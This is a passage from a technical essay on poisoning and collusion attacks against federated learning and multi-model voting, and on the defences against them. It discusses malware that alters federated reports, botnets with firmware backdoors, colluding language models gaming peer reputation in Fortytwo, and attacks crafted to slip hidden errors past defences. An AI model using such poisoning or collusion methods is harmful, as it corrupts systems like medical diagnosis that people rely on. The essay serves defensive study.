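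The argument about more profitable crimes is weaker for attackers who want one particular answer. Someone who needs a camera network to overlook a vehicle won't be satisfied with stolen passwords. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service already blocks fake clients. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before using federated learning at all. The advice is sensible, but their percentages apply only to services that have followed it.

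### Ten hospitals

In a consortium of ten hospitals, the attacker needs few clients, but each is hard to control. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks that manipulate model updates unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Mouri and colleagues argue that breaching several well-monitored networks is extremely difficult. These arguments are plausible, but they don't establish how much it would cost to control each client.

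At Mozaffari and colleagues' price of $100 per client, six hospitals would cost $600, which is unrealistically low. If breaking into each hospital cost $8,350, the six would cost as much as the 501 cameras, and the real price may well be much higher. But a high price per client is less reassuring when the attacker needs only a few. If six hospitals favour one diagnosis and four favour another, compromising two of the six reverses the result.

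The attacker might also be one of the members. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention competing banks as an example of clients that don't trust each other. A dishonest member controls one vote without breaking into anything. If it would otherwise have been among the six, it needs only one more hospital to reverse the result. A contract gives it something to lose if the others find out, but unlike the effort of breaking through a firewall, that deterrent depends on the chance of detection.

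### When one flaw opens many devices

So far, each additional client has required a separate purchase or break-in. That is often wrong when clients run the same software, because the attacker can use the same flaw against all of them. A better formula for the cost is then

$$\text{cost} = F + vk ,$$

where $F$ is the cost of finding the flaw or corrupting a software update, and $v$ is the cost of using it on one more client. If $v$ is close to zero, controlling a majority costs hardly more than controlling one client.

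Shared software can also raise the risk that an attacker controls a majority. Suppose that each of ten hospitals has a 5% chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that an attacker controls six or more hospitals is about three in a million. If instead the only way in is a flaw in software that all ten use, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of controlling a majority is 5%, because the attacker gets either all ten hospitals or none. An auditor who examined any single hospital would find the same 5% risk in both cases.

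Members of a federation are especially likely to share software because they need compatible programs to train and vote together. Professional maintenance may even increase the shared risk if one supplier maintains all the systems. The attacker doesn't need a flaw that affects every member. If six of the ten hospitals buy their monitors from one manufacturer, compromising that manufacturer's updates is enough to control the vote.

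Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that an insider at the application's developer could plausibly control 10% or more of the clients. They exclude this case because the insider could probably also control the server, and poisoning research normally assumes an honest server. The five heart monitors have no server. If they all take updates from one developer, an insider there could make all five report N for a dangerous signal, and the unanimous vote would look like strong evidence that the heartbeat was normal.

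Mouri and colleagues describe how an outsider might do something similar to a service like Gboard. The attacker spreads malware through an unknown flaw, a malicious app or a supplier. On each phone, the malware checks for signs of federated learning, such as certain installed packages or a known training schedule. It alters reports only if it finds them, so the attacker doesn't have to know in advance which phones run the application. The scenario is hypothetical, but it combines methods that real malware has used. Stuxnet, for example, infected computers widely but attacked only particular industrial control systems.

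### Botnets of 2025 and 2026

Criminals can take over millions of devices. In March 2026, the US Justice Department and authorities in Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. The operators mainly used the botnets to flood websites and networks with traffic.

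Kimwolf grew fastest. Its operators started it in October 2025 with help from Aisuru, and by March 2026 it had taken over more than two million Android devices, according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026). Most were cheap smart televisions and set-top boxes. Home routers normally block connections from outside, but Kimwolf got around them by going through devices in the home that already carried strangers' internet traffic. Security researchers published the flaw in January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets soon copied the method.

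Another botnet, XCPE, is a clearer example of shared software because its devices left the factory with a backdoor in their firmware. Google shut down the servers behind it in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) reports that the backdoor had brought more than 1.3 million Android television boxes under outside control. Google attributes the operation with high confidence to Videostrong, which made many of the boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes the backdoor as a deliberate source of income. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who installed their own programs on the boxes.

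Google also found the backdoor on some telehealth devices. Some of the infected television boxes carried Google's Android certification. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the manufacturer exploited a gap in Google's tests by installing the malicious code only after a device first started. Device verification, which services use to keep out fake clients, can therefore accept a genuine device that an attacker controls.

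Published botnet sizes can overstate how many devices an attacker controls at once. SocksEscort infected 369,000 devices over about 16 years, but Tom's Hardware reports that it had only about 8,000 routers in February 2026. The smaller number is the relevant one because an attacker can vote only with devices it controls at the time.

A large botnet does not automatically provide a large share of any particular vote, because its devices must run the right application. Kimwolf has two million devices, ten times the 200,000 in Mouri and colleagues' example of a system of a million. Suppose that 1% of Kimwolf's devices ran the application. The attacker would have 20,000 compromised clients, or 2% of the million, and almost no power over a system that admitted only its original clients. If the system also admitted fake clients, the attacker could install the application on the remaining 1.98 million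 devices and outvote the 980,000 honest clients by about two to one.

The 2% figure also applies only if infection is unrelated to whether a device runs the application. If a federated application were made for television boxes, a much larger share of its clients could belong to such a botnet, and the share could exceed half if the manufacturer of most of the boxes had installed a backdoor. None of these reports mentions an attack on a federated vote. But the criminals who bought access to XCPE could run their own programs on the boxes, and a program that changes a vote needs no more access than the programs they installed.

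Botnets also weaken the argument that skilled attackers have more profitable things to do. The operators of Kimwolf and JackSkid sold access to other criminals, as did the company behind XCPE. A botnet operator who wants to corrupt a vote can keep selling access to the same devices for advertising fraud, and that income helps cover the cost of the break-ins.

### If break-ins become automatic

AI systems that find flaws and break into networks with little human help would probably lower the cost of breaking into hospitals much more than the cost of hijacking cameras. A hijacked camera already costs only about $1 in Mozaffari and colleagues' model. Breaking into a hospital takes skilled people's time, and an attacker who wants several hospitals with different software has to pay for that time repeatedly.

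Suppose each hospital costs $100,000 to break into, so that a majority of six out of ten costs $600,000. If automation reduced the price by 90%, the six would cost $60,000, not much more than the 501 cameras. Differences between the hospitals' systems would then protect them less, because finding a new way into each one would cost less. Automation could also lower $F$, the cost of finding a flaw in software that many clients share, and reduce the need for engineers who keep malicious code compatible with a changing application.

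How far prices would fall is uncertain, since operators can use the same systems to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Automated break-ins also wouldn't help a fake hospital join a consortium that checks its members in person.

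## Defences and the assumption each rests on

Every defence against colluding clients relies on something the colluders don't control. Most published defences need honest clients to be in the majority. Others need an operator who decides which clients may join, a deadline before which nobody sees another client's report, or a few questions whose answers the operator already knows. If colluders gain control of what a defence relies on, they can defeat it even if it performed well in tests.

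### Ensembles with a guarantee

DeepSet-TM and ExpGuard both need an honest majority and were tested only against particular attacks. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, prove a guarantee that holds against any attack if the number of malicious clients stays below a limit. Their server trains many models, each with a small random group of clients, and the models vote on each prediction. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose groups include it.

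Suppose five hospitals train one model for each pair of hospitals, ten in all. Each hospital belongs to four pairs. If all ten models would classify a signal as N without an attack, one compromised hospital can change at most four of them, so N still wins six votes to four. Two compromised hospitals belong to seven pairs, so they can make V win seven to three. The guarantee for this signal therefore covers one malicious hospital. It would cover none if one of the ten models voted for V without an attack, because a single hospital could then force a five-five tie.

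In general, let $n$ clients form all possible groups of $k$, and let $m$ of the clients be malicious. The share of groups that include at least one malicious client is

$$a = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

In the worst case, every affected model switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2a$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of models that vote for these two classes without an attack, the answer is safe when

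$$p_1 - p_2 > 2a .$$

Cao and colleagues also prove that this limit is the best possible unless one makes assumptions about how the models learn.

The experiment used 1,000 clients that held equal numbers of handwritten-digit images. Groups of ten clients give about $10^{23}$ possible models, so 500 were trained to estimate the lead with high statistical confidence. Twenty malicious clients would affect 18.4% of the groups, so an answer is safe if its lead exceeds 36.7% of the models. The certified accuracy was 88%, which means that the ensemble classified 88% of the test images correctly and 20 malicious clients could not have changed those answers, whatever they sent.

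This guarantee requires far more than an honest majority. With groups of ten, 67 malicious clients out of 1,000 appear in just over half of the groups, so even a unanimous answer is safe against at most 66 malicious clients, or 6.6% of the total. Smaller groups raise the limit. With groups of one, the method becomes a simple vote among separately trained models, and a unanimous answer is safe against up to 499 malicious clients. But each model will probably be less accurate because it learns from only one client's data.

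Colluders can still attack questions on which the models disagree. The operator can see which questions these are, because the method calculates a separate limit for each one. The method can't calculate how many clients are malicious, and if the attacker can keep adding fake clients, no fixed limit will be high enough.

### A cap on each client's influence

In some systems, each client answers only a few of the questions. Viewers who rate videos are an example, as most videos receive few ratings. If three honest viewers and ten fake ones rate a video, the fake ones cast 77% of the ratings, even if the service has millions of honest users.

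*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a voting rule that limits how much any single voter can change any one score, a property known as Lipschitz resilience. The operator sets the limit. If it is $L$, $f$ colluders can change a score by at most $fL$. They can raise one option while lowering another, so they can reverse a lead only if it is at most $2fL$. With $L = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1, ten colluders can reverse leads of up to 0.2, however few honest voters have rated the two options.

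The cap applies to honest voters too. If only three hospitals have ever seen a rare heart rhythm, together they can raise its score by at most 0.03, which may not be enough for the right answer to win. Allouah and colleagues identify conditions under which their rule still recovers preferences that all voters share, even if each voter rates few options and uses its own scale. That result does not cover cases where only a few voters know the answer, because the preference is not shared by all.

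The cap also limits the influence of each identity but not the number of identities, so an attacker who can create 100 fake clients has 100 times the influence of an attacker with one.

### Reputation from peers

A system can instead give more weight to clients that have done well before. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network of language models that judge each other's answers. Every model answers the question, then compares randomly chosen pairs of the other models' answers and explains each choice in 50 to 100 tokens. The network combines these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for sports tournaments. It gives each answer $i$ a quality $\pi_i$, so that the probability of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is

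$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} .$$

The network estimates the qualities that best explain all the comparisons, giving more weight to judges with a high reputation. A model's reputation rises when its answer wins and when its comparisons agree with the final ranking.

On 198 graduate-level science questions, Larin and colleagues, who developed the network, report 85.9% accuracy for this method and 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. Reputation weights account for only a small part of the gain, since removing them lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The test doesn't show how much reputation would help against liars, because the network consisted of ordinary models.

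This kind of reputation depends on agreement with the group's decision, which may be wrong. If colluders win a vote with a false answer, they gain reputation and the honest models that opposed them lose it, so the next false answer wins more easily.

Larin and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of models that support each other suspiciously often. They record how often model $i$ ranks model $j$ in the top half, which would happen about half the time if rankings were random. The penalty starts when the rate is 20% higher than that, or 62% of rounds in a group of 35. At the lowest penalty setting they consider typical, the weight of two colluders who always support each other would fall to about 2%. Colluders who support each other in only 60% of rounds would escape the penalty. But good answers should rank highly more than half the time. If an honest judge ranks an excellent model in the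 top half in 90% of rounds, the same formula reduces the weight to about 6%.

In simulations by Larin and colleagues, running several colluding identities is unprofitable if the penalty is strong enough and joining costs much more than taking part. They compare the attacker's costs with the rewards the network pays for good answers. That comparison may not deter an attacker who wants one dangerous heartbeat to pass as normal, since that may be worth far more to it than the rewards.

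### Control over who joins

Reputation and caps both work better if the attacker can't create new clients freely. One way to prevent free creation is device verification, which uses a key built into the hardware to show that a report comes from a genuine device. The attacker then has to compromise real devices, which usually cost far more than fake clients. But the attacker may still control a verified device, as with the certified television boxes in the XCPE botnet.

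An operator can also make joining require more computation. In Fortytwo, a new model must answer test questions in its declared fields of expertise before it joins. The network varies the questions at random so that memorised answers don't help. Larin and colleagues argue that the computation needed for these tests deters attackers from creating many identities.

Honest clients also have to do the work of passing the test. An attacker who has to outvote unanimous honest clients does about as much work as all of them together, but one who only has to overcome a lead of 20 percentage points does about a fifth as much. Unless all clients take the test at the same time, the attacker can also use one good model to pass it under many names. Once a fake client has passed, it no longer needs a good model to send a false label.

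### Sealed reports

Sealed reports prevent colluders from seeing the honest reports before sending their own. In tests by Dhasade and colleagues, seeing those reports first helped colluders more than adding another malicious client did. Each client first publishes a hash of its report, a short code that anyone with the report can calculate but that doesn't reveal the report. After a deadline, all clients disclose their reports, and anyone can check each one against its hash.

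If a report contains only a label, and there are five possible labels, anyone could hash all five and see which hash matches the client's. The client therefore adds a long random number to the label before hashing it, and discloses both later.

Colluders might still gain by refusing to open a sealed report. Suppose an attacker controls two of five monitors and seals a report of V on one and Q on the other. The three honest monitors then open reports of N, V and Q. If the attacker doesn't open its Q, V wins with two votes, and if it doesn't open its V, Q wins. The system should therefore treat a client's failure to open its report as misconduct, although an honest device may also fail to do so because it lost its connection.

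Sealing doesn't prevent colluders from agreeing beforehand, for example through an instruction in malware. They can also still estimate the group's result from their own models' scores. In Proof of Swarm, each round would need its own seal, and a compromised device could still use what it learned in one round to choose its vote in the next.

### Questions with known answers

An operator who knows some of the answers can check clients against those answers instead of against each other. The reports from clients A to E couldn't show on their own whether A and B or C, D and E were inverting their answers. Suppose honest clients are right 90% of the time, and the operator knows that the answer to one question is yes. A and B reported yes, and the others reported no. The probability of these reports is $0.9^5$ if A and B are honest and $0.1^5$ if C, D and E are. The reports are therefore 59,049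 times as likely if A and B are honest, even though A and B are the minority.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study a more general form of this idea, which they call the semi-verified model. A learner has $n$ data points, of which an unknown share $\alpha$ is genuine and the rest may be anything, plus a small number of points known to be genuine. When $\alpha$ is one half or less, the false data can imitate the structure of real data so closely that several explanations fit equally well. The learner can then use the verified points to help choose between them.

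The operator of a vote can mix questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of all questions are checks and clients can't recognise them. Over 400 questions, an honest client that is right 90% of the time would get about 18 of the 20 checks right, while one that always lies would get none. A client that lies on 20 questions has a 64% chance of lying on at least one check, but a single wrong answer also looks like an honest mistake, and a client that lies only once will almost certainly go undetected.

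Checks also reveal shared mistakes that won the vote, but they have to cover the cases the attacker targets. If malware changes its reports only for dangerous rhythms, checks that contain only normal heartbeats won't catch it.

In training, the equivalent is a small dataset that the server trusts. *FLTrust* (2020) describes a server that collects such a dataset and uses it to calculate its own model update in each round. The server then gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. In tests on six datasets, this worked against a large share of malicious clients, including some that had adapted their attack to the defence. The final models were as good as those from ordinary federated learning without an attack.

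The method assumes an honest server with representative data instead of an honest majority of clients. Hospitals that don't share records may have trouble providing such data. If the trusted data lack a rare heart rhythm, the server's update contains little information about it, and colluders may be able to change how the model handles that rhythm while their updates otherwise resemble the server's.

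### Votes that others can recompute

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) combines sealed reports with checks that anyone can repeat. Hospitals train a shared model without a server, and small committees of hospitals decide which updates to accept.

1. Each client trains the model on its own data. It publishes a hash of its update and the size of the change in each of the model's four blocks of parameters.
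2. After everyone has published, each client sends its full update to a committee of four to six others. A public ledger determines who they are, so no client can choose its judges.
3. Each committee member compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds. It rejects the update if at least two of the four sizes are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median, or if the update clearly points in the opposite direction.
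4. The member publishes its vote along with the numbers behind it. Votes count in proportion to reputation, and the system accepts an update that wins more than half of the weight.

Committee members can also collude by rejecting good updates to damage a rival's reputation, which Abed and colleagues call bad-mouthing. Since the sizes and the committee assignments are public, any client can repeat the size comparison and prove that such a vote was false. The direction test requires the full updates, so outsiders can't repeat it. But if a member rejects a client's update, the client can challenge the vote, and the member must then disclose the updates it used.

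The system permanently removes only clients that have provably broken the rules. A rejected update may come from a hospital with unusual patients, so it only lowers the sender's reputation. If a new client has three updates in a row rejected after the first five rounds, its reputation falls below the threshold and the system suspends it for five rounds. Each further suspension lasts twice as long as the previous one.

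Abed and colleagues simulated 20 clients that learned to recognise nine types of colon tissue. The clients' data differed moderately. The table shows how the system dealt with several kinds of dishonest client.

| Dishonest clients among the 20 | Dishonest clients removed or suspended | Honest clients lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.6% |
| 3 bad-mouthing | 3 | 0 | 76.7% |
| 6 bad-mouthing | 6 | 0 | 76.8% |
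| 9 bad-mouthing | 9 | 0 | 75.8% |
| 6 bad-mouthing and 4 poisoning | 6 | 4 | 67.7% |
| 4 sending slightly altered copies of others' updates | 0 | 0 | 77.2% |

Recomputation caught every bad-mouthing client, even when there were nine, because each vote could be proved false without relying on other clients' opinions. But these clients used a crude strategy of rejecting every update they saw. A more careful attacker could publish a false direction-test result that matched its vote, and nobody would notice unless the victim issued a challenge.

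In the combined attack, the four poisoners used the method of Fang and colleagues, which tailors false updates to a particular defence. The system caught none of them, but it removed the six bad-mouthing clients and suspended four honest ones. This raised the poisoners' share of active clients from 4 in 20 to 4 in 10, and accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. Without the suspensions, the share would have risen only to 4 in 14, or 29%.

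Altered copies also escaped detection, but they hardly affected accuracy because they stayed close to honest updates. If the system seals updates, it is unclear how a client could obtain another client's current update before the deadline unless that client shares it.

When Abed and colleagues tested the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the false updates looked more typical than the honest ones. False updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the committee's median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates, and the system rejected none of the false ones. Four such attackers among 20 lowered accuracy by less than a point, but Abed and colleagues expect informed attacks to matter more as the attackers' share grows.

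The committees' median also depends on an honest majority. When eight of the 20 clients reversed the direction of their updates, accuracy stayed at 77.6%. When ten did, accuracy fell to 13.2% and the system rejected 96% of honest updates. Eleven attackers who added independent random noise reduced accuracy only to 73.1%, because they didn't push the median in a common direction.

Recomputing a prediction in a live vote would be simpler in principle. A hospital could publish a hash of its model in advance, and an auditor could later run the same heart signal through the model and compare the result with the hospital's report. This would expose a device that changes its model's answers, but not one whose model the attacker had already corrupted. The auditor would also need access to the model, unless the hospital supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a model produced an answer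 without revealing the model. However, Larin and colleagues cite 2022 work in which a proof for one prediction by an image classifier took more than 24 hours.

### Several models, one of them good

If most clients may be malicious and the operator has no trusted data, the operator can't be sure which of several answers is right, but it may be able to narrow them to a short list. This is called list-decodable learning. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to federated training. The server keeps $q$ models instead of one and repeats the following procedure.

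1. It picks a model from the list at random and sends it to a randomly chosen client, which trains it further.
2. It adds the result to the list, which now contains $q+1$ models, and sends the whole list to all clients.
3. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients test the models on their own data and vote for the best.
4. The server discards the model with the fewest votes.

Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of the clients is honest and that they all vote for the same model. With $q+1$ models, the one with the fewest votes can't have more than $1/(q+1)$ of the total. The honest clients' model is therefore safe if $\gamma > 1/(q+1)$, which is true whenever

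$$q \geq \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \right\rfloor .$$

If 40% of the clients are honest, two models are enough to include the honest clients' choice in each vote. To finish ahead of that choice, two other models would each need at least 40% of the votes, but the malicious clients have only 60% in total. If 20% are honest, the server needs five models.

The server must know the minimum share of honest clients to decide how long the list should be. Liu and colleagues' proof also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so that they tend to prefer the same model. Hospitals with different patients might split their votes, and the malicious clients could then eliminate each of the good models. Training is also slow, because a round is certain to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. With two models and 40% honest clients, that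 happens in one round out of five.

In a test with 35 clients, 21 of them malicious, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten characters from 62 classes. Under the most damaging of six attacks, their method reached 71% accuracy, while ordinary averaging and three robust alternatives reached 1% or less. These figures are for the best model on the final list, which the researchers identified by testing every model on the clients' data. A real server would also have to identify that model.

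The server can't ask the clients to vote on the models, because the malicious majority would win. Liu and colleagues suggest that each client test the models on its own data and use the one it prefers. That works for a hospital that wants a model for itself, but a person without data can't choose this way. A small amount of trusted data would also help. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that a learner can produce a short list from untrusted data, then use a few verified points to select from it. But the selection can't be better than the best option on the list, and earlier methods produced inaccurate lists.

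A test of average accuracy may also miss a model that fails only on rare cases. If colluders train a model that is highly accurate except on one dangerous rhythm, honest clients whose data doesn't include that rhythm may vote for the model.

The same idea works for a vote on a single question. If at least 40% of the clients are honest and agree on the right label, that label gets at least 40% of the votes, and at most two labels can get that many. Suppose two of five monitors honestly report V and three compromised ones report N. A simple count gives N, but a list of every label with at least two votes contains both. A doctor who sees N and V on the list knows to examine the patient. The attacker cannot hide the dangerous rhythm, but it can cause false alarms at any time by adding a wrong label to the list.

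### Separate models for separate groups

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts clients into groups with similar updates, combines the updates within each group, and returns each result only to that group's members. If the sorting works, honest clients receive a model trained only by honest clients, while malicious clients receive their own corrupted model. The system doesn't need to identify which group is honest, so a malicious majority gains nothing from its size.

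The sorting works only if honest updates resemble each other more than they resemble malicious ones. FoolsGold relies on nearly the opposite, that colluders are more alike than honest clients. Wang and colleagues compare how similar each client is to all the others, which they found more reliable than comparing the updates directly. They also split the work among several servers and use cryptography to keep the updates secret, assuming fewer than half of the servers are malicious. When they trained an image classifier, a round took 48 seconds with these protections and 24 seconds without.

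In tests with 100 clients and handwritten digits, the baseline for the honest group's model was one that the same number of honest clients trained without any attack. With 60% malicious clients, the system reached 95.2% to 97.5% accuracy under four attacks that aimed to lower it, compared with a baseline of 97.7%. With 90% malicious clients, it reached 93.7% to 96.8%, compared with a baseline of 96.9%.

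Attacks that resembled honest training were harder to keep out. In one, the malicious clients took images of 7 from old Swedish church records, which look unlike most modern 7s, and labelled them as 1. The honest group's model misread 2.3% of such images when 60% of the clients were malicious, and 9.3% when 90% were. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own system, in which malicious clients tried to keep their updates close to honest ones while teaching the model a hidden error. This attack succeeded less than 1% of the time in these tests. Attackers that imitated honest clients closely enough to join their group had little effect on the model.

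This approach protects the members of the group, but an outsider who asks for a diagnosis would receive one answer from each group and have to decide which to trust. In a vote on one question, the groups would be the clients that reported N and the clients that reported V, so each group's members would get back only what they had already reported.

### The defences compared

The shares in the table come from different attacks and tasks, so they don't rank the defences.

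| Defence | Assumption | Malicious share tolerated | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ensemble (Cao and colleagues) | An honest server, a known number of clients and a wide lead among the models | 2% in the certified test; at most 6.6% with groups of ten among 1,000 clients | Questions on which the models disagree |
| Cap on influence (Allouah and colleagues) | Few malicious identities | No fixed share; the possible damage grows with each colluder | Fake clients, and questions that few honest clients can answer |
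| Peer-ranked reputation (Larin and colleagues) | Honest clients hold most of the reputation | Less than half of the total reputation at best | Colluders who win votes gain reputation |
| Device verification and entry tests | Identities are costly to obtain | Depends on the voting rule | Genuine devices under the attacker's control |
| Sealed reports | A common deadline, and every client opens its report | Depends on the voting rule | Agreements made beforehand |
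| Questions with known answers | Clients can't recognise the checks | No fixed limit | Rare lies, and cases the checks don't cover |
| Trusted dataset (*FLTrust*) | An honest server with representative data | More than half | Cases missing from the dataset |
| Recomputed votes (Abed and colleagues) | An honest majority among active clients | 8 of 20 with reversed updates; failed at 10 | False updates that look typical, and suspensions of honest clients |
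| List of models (Liu and colleagues) | A known minimum of honest clients with similar data | 60% in the test described | Someone must choose from the list |
| Separate groups (Wang and colleagues) | Honest updates are similar, and most servers are honest | Up to 90% in tests | Attackers who resemble honest clients, and no single answer for outsiders |
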